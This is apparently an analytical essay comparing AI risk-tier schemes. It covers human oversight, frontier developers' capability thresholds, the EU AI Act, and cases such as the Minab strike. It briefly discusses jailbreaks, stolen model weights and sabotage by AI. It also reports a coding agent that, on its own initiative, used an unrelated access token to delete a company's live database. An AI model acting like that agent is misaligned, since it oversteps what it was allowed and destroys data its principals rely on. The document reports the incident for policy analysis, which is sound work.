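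One technical remedy is to hide the AI's opinion when it is likely to do more harm than good. The researchers in the knee experiment estimated what would have happened if clinicians had not seen the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans in the riskiest range of its output. Cases in which the AI misled a clinician would have fallen by 41.7%, cases in which it corrected one by only 3.2%, and total errors by 8.6%. The researchers calculated these figures from the existing readings and did not test the change in a new round.

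### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many called for limiting fully automated decisions and preserving human discretion. But there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their own abilities with a system's to make better decisions. The rules may then give a flawed tool undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who supervises the tool. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on oversight as a safeguard.

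The argument claims that reviewers often fail to catch errors and that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. The experiments on mammograms and patient messages support the first claim, though the Allegheny data show that reviewers can succeed under good conditions. None of the experiments tests the second claim. It is a reasonable suspicion, and the EDPS warns against using oversight as an excuse to adopt such tools, but confirming it would require studying how agencies decide what to buy.

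One reply, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that imperfect reviewers were much better than none. Nobody knew about the glitch in the Allegheny tool at the time, so if the tool had made the decisions itself, every wrong score would have taken effect. This is an argument against removing human reviewers, but it doesn't address Green's objection to relying on reviewers whom nobody has tested.

Sterz and colleagues reply that oversight can work if the person in charge meets four conditions:

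- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an override that the organisation ignores.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders fails this condition.
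- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

The conditions fit the experiments quite well. The Allegheny staff had the records they needed and the power to act on them. The recruiters and lenders had the power to choose, but some wanted to favour certain applicants, so their intentions did not fit the role. California's test for human involvement covers only some of the conditions, because it leaves out the reviewer's intentions.

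The four conditions have a weakness as a basis for giving credit for oversight, though, because reviewers can appear to meet them and still miss many errors. The 10 NHS readers were experienced professionals who could recommend a recall and presumably wanted to find cancer. An assessor might well have approved them, but when they used AI, they missed 61% of the cancers it failed to mark. Sterz and colleagues could answer that the readers lacked epistemic access to those cancers, or that the lack of a mark weakened their attention. That may be true, but the assessor would have needed a test to find out.

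Gaube and colleagues add that a reviewer who catches few individual errors can still be useful. They distinguish error detection from handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a hospital whose radiologists miss the software's subtle mistakes still needs them when the software stops working. But being ready to take over does not reduce the harm from unnoticed errors, so it is a weak reason to put a system in a lower risk tier.

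Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the four conditions, because an agency could use the conditions to design its oversight and Srivastava's planted errors to test it. If its staff miss most of the errors even with plenty of time, they may lack the information they need, which hiring more reviewers would not fix.

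## Frontier models: thresholds set by capability, release decided by remaining risk

A hospital can test how many of a scan tool's errors its radiologists catch. The developer of a general-purpose model has no known group of users to test, because it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. The same model may mark essays for a teacher, rank job applicants for a recruiter and explain a laboratory method to a biologist. A regulator can classify the recruiter's product using a list of uses such as the EU AI Act's Annex III, but to classify the model itself, the regulator would have to pick one of those uses or treat the model as if it had all of them.

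Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use capability thresholds instead. They first judge what a model could help someone do, then decide whether safeguards reduce the danger enough to release the model.

Much of the supervision is automatic. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes four layers in a plan first published in October 2024: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of completions, and a rapid response when somebody finds a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). Human reviewers handle the unclear cases.

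### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets thresholds for four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with bad goals, and automated research. A model would cross the automated research threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The weapons thresholds depend only on what the model can do, regardless of safeguards. The sabotage threshold also depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to, so a company could stay below it by restricting that access.

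Anthropic considers safeguards later, in a Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, the company has to assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. A new model doesn't need its own Risk Report, but Anthropic promises to publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

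Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets no maximum for the remaining risk. Earlier versions were stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a list of its own plans and a list of recommendations for the industry. Under the recommendations, each developer should give a "strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it.

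Remaining risk informs Anthropic's decision to release a model but doesn't settle it. The company reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and can't yet make the strong argument. But it can release a model even when the risk from the whole industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own model adds little to that risk. If that reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

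Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's summary, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible to be tracked in this way. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm.

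OpenAI tries to measure the full capability an attacker could extract, including by testing versions of the model trained not to refuse, so safeguards don't count at this stage either. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal group reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

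OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon afterwards, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, since ISO 26262 at least gives car makers target rates for random hardware failures at its stricter levels, even if the evidence about drivers is thin.

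OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in August 2026. After internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, a then-unreleased model, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This uncertainty was enough to prompt a public warning, much as missing evidence can raise a device's class in US medical law. The Preparedness Framework is still in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in a separate document published in May 2026 to explain its compliance with EU and Californian rules.

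Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also addresses models that might undermine human control. DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches a misuse level, DeepMind must write a safety case showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate.

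### The AI Act's systemic-risk category

The EU AI Act also has a tier for the most capable models. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That figure is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the resulting capabilities. A small model that learned from a larger one's answers could be dangerous but fall below the threshold, while a huge model trained mainly on weather data could be harmless but exceed it. Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a model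 below the threshold, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

Filters and monitoring do not change the computing figure, but they matter for the duties that follow, which include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Providers can show how they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

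The Code requires signatories to set out risk tiers for each systemic risk, unless tiers don't suit that risk. The tiers must be measurable, be defined at least partly by capability, and include at least one that the signatory's model hasn't reached. For biology, a signatory might place a model that repeats textbook knowledge in a low tier, one that helps a novice make a known weapon in a middle tier, and one that replaces a rare specialist in the top tier.

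The provider must also write acceptance criteria for the risk at each tier. At this point it takes its safeguards into account, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must not release the model. Evidence about remaining risk therefore matters more here than under Annex III.

Providers write their own criteria, and the Code tries to compensate for this weakness by making named people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who fill them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The roles are no longer separate if the manager who wants to launch a model also checks whether its risk is acceptable.

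Following the Code also gives providers less legal certainty than following a harmonised standard would. According to European Parliament Research, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that the provider complies with the Act, and by October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested one for general-purpose models.

| Framework | What triggers a threshold | Do safeguards count at that point? | What the developer must show about remaining risk |
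|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to contribute to catastrophic harm; for sabotage, also how the system is used | No, except where limited access reduces the chance of sabotage | How much risk is left, and whether the benefits justify it |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in three areas | No | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | No | A safety case shows that the risk is acceptable |
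| AI Act and Code of Practice | Capabilities like those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | No | Each systemic risk meets the provider's own acceptance criteria, with a margin |

### One biological threshold, from test to release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses this second threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, through the whole process from design to use.

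Anthropic adopted the current wording of CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The company then applied the new wording to a series of increasingly capable models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
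|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed |

In June, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people seeking to cause harm. This was arguably enough, or very nearly enough, to cross CB-2 under the old wording, but not under the new wording, because the model still couldn't replace the specialist. The new wording may well describe the danger better, since a model that only speeds up an expert team is less alarming than one that makes the expert unnecessary. But the change also shows that a company can move a threshold shortly before its models approach it.

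Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests, explains the September decision by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2. Opus 5.5's test results were only modestly different, and it hadn't improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic also classified it as CB-1 but not CB-2.

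*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes evidence from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare earths scenario.

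Those results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time. CB-2 requires more than that, and other results suggest that the model falls short of it. No report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and treating minor variations on existing work as new. A team that relied on the model instead of a specialist would presumably follow some of this bad advice.

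Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic's policy doesn't give one, and the company acknowledges that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement before it mattered, such as someone finding a way to work around the model's poor judgement. The doubt seems justified, because the method compares each new model with the last one, and many modest improvements can add up to a large one.

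For a CB-1 model, Anthropic's policy requires classifiers, special access rules for trusted users, efforts to find jailbreaks, and security controls. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of requests. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the "expanded biological safeguards" it had applied to earlier models, so it appears to have adopted many of the protections planned for CB-2 without deciding that the model was CB-2.

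That makes the threshold decision less important than it seems. If Anthropic had placed Opus 5.5 above CB-2, the main additions to its own plans would have been work on detecting the most worrying threats early and advice for policymakers. The recommendations for the industry differ more above the threshold, where they suggest security strong enough to resist leading state hackers, but Anthropic hasn't committed to meeting them on its own.

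Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The capability judgement is the same for both, so the difference in release depends entirely on the safeguards and the users.

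The statement of remaining risk can be quite brief. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, but judged the remaining risk with safeguards in place to be very low though not negligible. The two judgements are consistent because the first is about what the model can do, and the second is about what people are likely to achieve with it once it has safeguards. But "very low" is hard to check without a number, or at least a range.

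### What a trial with 153 novices found

Capability tests can overstate what people achieve in a laboratory. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks. One group could use AI models and the other relied on the internet.

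The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Anthropic had already applied its stronger weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices. The trial suggests that novices using models of that period posed less danger than a model's high score on a biology test might imply.

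This result doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if the completion rate had risen above 20%. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have been anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

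The result may not hold for the models of late 2026, which give better technical answers and can work through long tasks on their own. People have also had more practice using them, which matters because much of the difficulty in a laboratory is knowing what to ask when something goes wrong. A model that can interpret a photo of a failed experiment might help where written instructions did not.

The trial also bears on only one of the two thresholds. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, whom the participants resemble at least roughly. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that may already have skilled laboratory staff and lack only a rare kind of expertise, so a novice's trouble with basic technique is not relevant to them. Updating the CB-1 result would require a new trial with current models, and learning much about CB-2 would require a different kind of trial.

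### Why the first stage ignores safeguards

One reason to judge a model without its safeguards is that they can fail for many users at once. A radiologist who misses one tumour doesn't make other radiologists miss the next one, but if somebody posts a reliable jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it the same day. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests in tests can therefore do much worse in the week after a jailbreak spreads.

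Unlike errors in a scan, attackers also adapt to evade review. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model's full abilities could speed up. A classifier that checks one harmless-looking question at a time may be unable to detect the larger plan.

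Theft is a separate problem, because someone who copies the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can run it without the developer's filters. As an invented example, suppose a model would cause 100 points of expected harm a year if everyone could use it without filters, and the filters prevent 99% of that, leaving 1 point. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the weights, which would bring back all 100 points of harm, the total rises to about 6. Halving the chance of theft would then remove about 2.5 points, compared with only 1 point for perfect filters.

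Whether theft or jailbreaks pose the greater risk depends on who would misuse the model. In 2025, Anthropic decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that a model's help with known weapons would be dangerous only if many people could use the model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. That argument is reasonable for novices, but a state weapons programme would need only one stolen copy.

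Developers have the least control over open-weight models, which they publish for anyone to download. The developer can't see what people ask, block a user or recall a copy after a jailbreak appears. Users can train the model further until it stops refusing. Whoever runs a copy controls any supervision of it, and that person may intend to do harm. A scheme that gives credit for oversight should therefore give almost no credit for the developer's monitoring once the weights are public.

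Not every open-weight model is dangerous. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, and if the model still lacks the knowledge after further training, its capability is lower. This kind of safeguard should count at the first stage because it goes wherever the weights go. But the developer has to test the model after serious attempts to restore the missing ability, because testing only the published version could underestimate what the model can do. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not those with systemic risk.

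The circularity that arises with the hospital applies here too: a developer whose filters moved a model below the threshold could then drop them.

### When capability overstates the danger

However, a hosted model with good filters and vetted users can be much safer than you would expect from its capability. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have identical abilities, but to misuse them someone would have to defeat Fable's safeguards or pass the vetting for Mythos. Ranking both alongside a published copy of the same weights would predict harm poorly. In the invented example, the published copy causes 100 points of harm and the hosted model about 6.

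When a developer treats capability as danger, it also restricts people who mean no harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which allowed it to offer the model for other work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring some risky work such as virology and toxicology. Many of the earlier blocks had presumably stopped ordinary students and researchers. Blocking their questions for a few months is justified if it prevents a catastrophe, but nobody knows how many attempts at harm the extra blocks stopped, if any.

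Anthropic faced a similar trade-off in cybersecurity with Opus 5.5 and chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. A developer can adjust that balance for every user at once, which a hospital can't do with its radiologists.

The objection is more persuasive about release than about the threshold. None of the three companies has to withhold a model just because it crosses a High level or CB-1. The developer must then have safeguards and make an argument about the remaining risk, so a model with effective safeguards can still be released. Ignoring safeguards at the threshold stage would overstate danger mainly if a regulator banned models on capability alone, or if people read the thresholds as a ranking of how much harm models do.

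The objection also assumes that access controls and monitoring work, which has to be shown. Developers have one advantage over hospitals here, because they can attack their own filters thousands of times and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. They can then estimate the share of known attacks that get through. But they can't test against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a good result should count for less than the same catch rate in radiology.

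### What Oxford's expert meeting proposed

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to discuss how tiers for advanced AI should work. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes a different starting point from the companies'. It defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with responses chosen in advance.

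Developers would quantify the probability and severity of harm where possible. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. If the estimates would be too uncertain, developers would work through a core set of scenarios instead, and they would use tiers based on capability only as a last resort.

The memo gives three reasons for going beyond capability tests. A model's abilities can be uneven, so a test may miss the one that matters. A test also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting might reveal more. Finally, a test doesn't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. To estimate that, a developer also needs to know who might misuse the model and what resources they have, and governments are often better able to find this out.

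This approach suits cyberattacks fairly well. Caputo and colleagues note that AI will probably cause minor incidents before major ones, and that organisations already report many attacks, so analysts can correct their estimates as they go. It suits biological weapons much less, because there have been very few mass attacks and waiting for one to improve an estimate would be unacceptable. If a company put a precise probability on CB-2 harm today, the figure would mostly reflect its experts' guesses, although even guesses would let outsiders see what "very low" means.

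The participants also wanted safety buffers, so that a model near a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are poor and where the possible harm is worse. Anthropic applied expanded safeguards to a model just below CB-2, which has a similar effect, but the company chose the buffer case by case.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to link safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a developer could choose any combination of safeguards that reduced the expected harm to an acceptable level. In their example, which uses arbitrary figures, the developer could compare other options with a technique that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. Alternatively, a regulator could require certain safeguards at each tier whatever they cost. A risk budget gives developers a reason to find cheaper and better safeguards, but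 it needs reliable figures for how well each one works. A fixed requirement looks safer for protection against theft, where a single failure can undo all the other safeguards.

A risk budget lets safeguards move a model into a lower tier, which gives them more credit than the company frameworks do. The memo limits that credit because, it says, attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards. While they can, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the developer applies, and the developer shouldn't release it until the safeguards can withstand attack.

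A model's tier can also change over time. Developers would classify a model before training, based on a forecast of its abilities, and again during training, before release and after release. A new jailbreak or a newly skilled group of attackers could move a released model into a higher tier even if the model itself hasn't changed. If the model is hosted, the developer can respond by adding a filter the same day. Reclassifying an open-weight model does little once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the developer would have to allow for future attacks before publishing the weights.

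For now, companies mostly set the acceptable level of risk themselves. The memo leaves that decision to public deliberation and governments, because competitive pressure gives companies a reason to set the level too high.

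## The same systems under each scheme

Developers' capability thresholds, the EU's list of uses and residual risk measure different things, so one way to compare them is to classify the same systems under all three. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* states the rule that risk tiers are supposed to follow: "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." A scheme that follows it should pass six tests:

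1. It ranks systems in order of the harm they cause.
2. It leaves few dangerous systems in lenient tiers.
3. It puts few safe systems in strict tiers.
4. Different assessors put the same system in the same tier.
5. Providers can't change the tier without changing the danger.
6. Somebody can apply it before the system is in use.

The second and third tests trade off against each other. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and a scheme puts 20 systems in its strict tier, including 8 of the dangerous ones. It misses 20% of the dangerous systems and burdens only 13% of the safe ones, yet most of the strict tier is safe because dangerous systems are rare. If a regulator widened the tier to 40 systems and caught all 10, it would burden 18 more safe systems to find 2 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as burdening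 a safe one.

### Six systems compared

In this table, the domain tier comes from the EU AI Act and the capability thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured residual harm for most of these systems.

| System | Domain tier | Capability threshold | Residual harm under realistic oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | High-risk | Not covered | Moderate; recruiters may never see the people it ranks low |
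| Benefits-fraud flagging tool | High-risk | Not covered | High if officials can't check the reason for a flag |
| Therapy or companion chatbot | Usually not high-risk | Self-harm not covered | Low per conversation, possibly high in total |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Usually not high-risk | Depends on the model; accidental damage mostly not covered | High if it can delete data without approval, otherwise much lower |
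| Open-weight frontier model | No listed use of its own, but probably in the systemic-risk category | Probably crosses at least one | Very uncertain, with a small chance of catastrophe |
| Military targeting aid | Excluded from the Act | Not covered as a use | High; an uncaught error can kill many people |

### Hiring and benefits tools

The AI Act treats a CV-ranking tool as high-risk at every employer, while residual harm depends on what the recruiter does. The two schemes differ less than this suggests. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications and a recruiter reads the 200 that the tool ranks highest. The recruiter can turn down weak candidates among the 200 but can't find a strong one ranked 3,000th, so the catch rate for that kind of error is zero, however diligent the recruiter is. The Act arguably overburdens an employer whose staff read all 5,000 applications, but a ranking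 tool saves that employer little work.

Reviewers of a benefits-fraud tool are in a better position to prevent harm, at least in theory. Much of the harm comes from false accusations, and the reviewers see all of these because they check the people the tool flags.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how such a review can fail. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could compare a score with the caller's account, but the Dutch officials had a suspicion with no stated reason, which is hard to disprove.

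The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion through separate investigations of childcare agencies, and strict rules let the authority reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so some families would have been ruined even with a better model.

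The Act's list works well here because it covers AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The exemptions for minor tasks don't apply to a tool that profiles applicants. Capability thresholds would not have covered the Dutch model, which had no ability that any frontier developer tracks. A law that applied only when no human decides might not have covered it either, because an official reviewed the flagged applications.

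### Chatbots that nobody supervises

Most therapy and companion chatbots fall outside the Act's high-risk tier, although the user may be unable to judge the advice. None of the three developers has a threshold that covers encouraging self-harm. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns severe harm on a large scale.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that he had confided in ChatGPT for months, and that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one ended the conversations or alerted his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

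If the complaint is right about the flags, the system detected the danger hundreds of times, and the weak point was intervention. Detection reduces harm only if it leads to a useful response. The moderation system might have earned an excellent score if it had been tested alone.

One death can't show how dangerous chatbots are on average, because some users would have harmed themselves anyway and others may be alive because a chatbot sent them to a crisis line. But many people are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week at the 800 million weekly users it then reported. If the chatbot made matters seriously worse for one in a thousand of them, a figure invented for illustration, it would harm 1,200 people a week. Hardly any hiring tool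 reaches enough people to do comparable damage. The ranking of chatbots against hiring tools depends heavily on the true figure.

ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but people use it as a confidant whether or not OpenAI intends them to. A list of high-risk applications that added "therapy chatbots" might therefore leave out the product with the most vulnerable users.

### A coding agent with access to live data

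On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how it happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
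3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider.
4. It sent one command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, together with the backups stored in it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, within half an hour of Railway's chief executive speaking to Crane.

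The AI Act usually doesn't classify an agent like this as high-risk unless it is part of a larger high-risk system, and PocketOS's agent was only doing maintenance. Capability thresholds don't help much either. The cyberattack thresholds concern what a model could help an attacker do, but this agent needed no unusual skill, only a token it should not have been able to use.

Classifying by residual harm fits this case much better, but the important safeguards were technical. A person monitoring the agent could hardly have stepped in within nine seconds. A compulsory confirmation would have helped, and "delete the live database?" is much easier for a reviewer to judge than a long log of an agent's steps. Railway has since added a delay before such deletions take effect. The same model with the same instructions is now less dangerous on Railway, but classifying it by intended purpose or capability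 would miss this change.

The list's defenders can fairly reply that the Act's high-risk tier is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights, which a lost booking database rarely threatens. On that view, the Act doesn't understate the agent's risk, because the tier is meant for other kinds of harm. The reply would be weaker if the database had belonged to a hospital.

### Open-weight frontier models

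The list of uses barely applies to an open-weight frontier model until somebody builds a product from it, although the Act's systemic-risk category fills part of that gap. A capability threshold classifies the model most clearly, because the developer can test it before publishing it.

Residual harm is hardest to estimate for this system. If publishing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is 0.1 deaths a year, and a widely used companion chatbot could easily be worse. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities, and the trial with 153 novices provides little evidence about what a skilled team could do with a current model.

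Waiting for evidence is also riskier here, because a developer can't recall published weights the way Railway could patch its system after one bad afternoon. That favours a strict tier based on capability, even if the best guess of expected harm is low. Some harmless models will then face strict rules, so the scheme does worse on the third test to do better on the second.

### The strike on the school in Minab

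On 28 February 2026, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that can suggest targets and help staff plan strikes.

Accounts agree that the underlying mistake was an outdated US military record, which still listed the school's site as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound that had once included it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, cites officials who said that some analysts had noticed the walls, separate entrances and playground, but that this information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*,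 citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes an analyst's note that was missed and systems that did not exchange data.

Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed intelligence work done by people. On this account, the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that US Central Command had compiled over decades, and AI mostly helped with moving or unidentified targets. Months later, Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day of the war, and some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a site that people wrongly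 put on a list years earlier. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

Whichever account is right, human review failed. Albergotti describes lawyers who examine the target list and reviewers who check targets again in the last day or two before a strike. But reviewers who relied on the same outdated record as the software had little reason to object. Two checks based on one database protect much less than two independent ones, however many people carry them out. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

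Speed can make this worse. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking each one independently for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI produces bad results faster and on a larger scale. On that account, the AI itself need not have made a mistake about the school.

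Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Such a measure of the software's ability would have been little use at Minab, because people could attack the wrong building without the software misidentifying an object.

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a targeting aid has no tier. EU legislators excluded military AI because defence is largely a matter for Member States and international law, not because they failed to recognise the danger. The Act would not bind US forces in any case. The tiers are therefore an incomplete ranking of dangerous AI, since they leave out some of the most lethal systems.

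### What incident databases can and can't show

These four events were chosen because they went badly, so they can't show how often a scheme is right. Two projects have labelled much larger sets of incidents with AI Act tiers.

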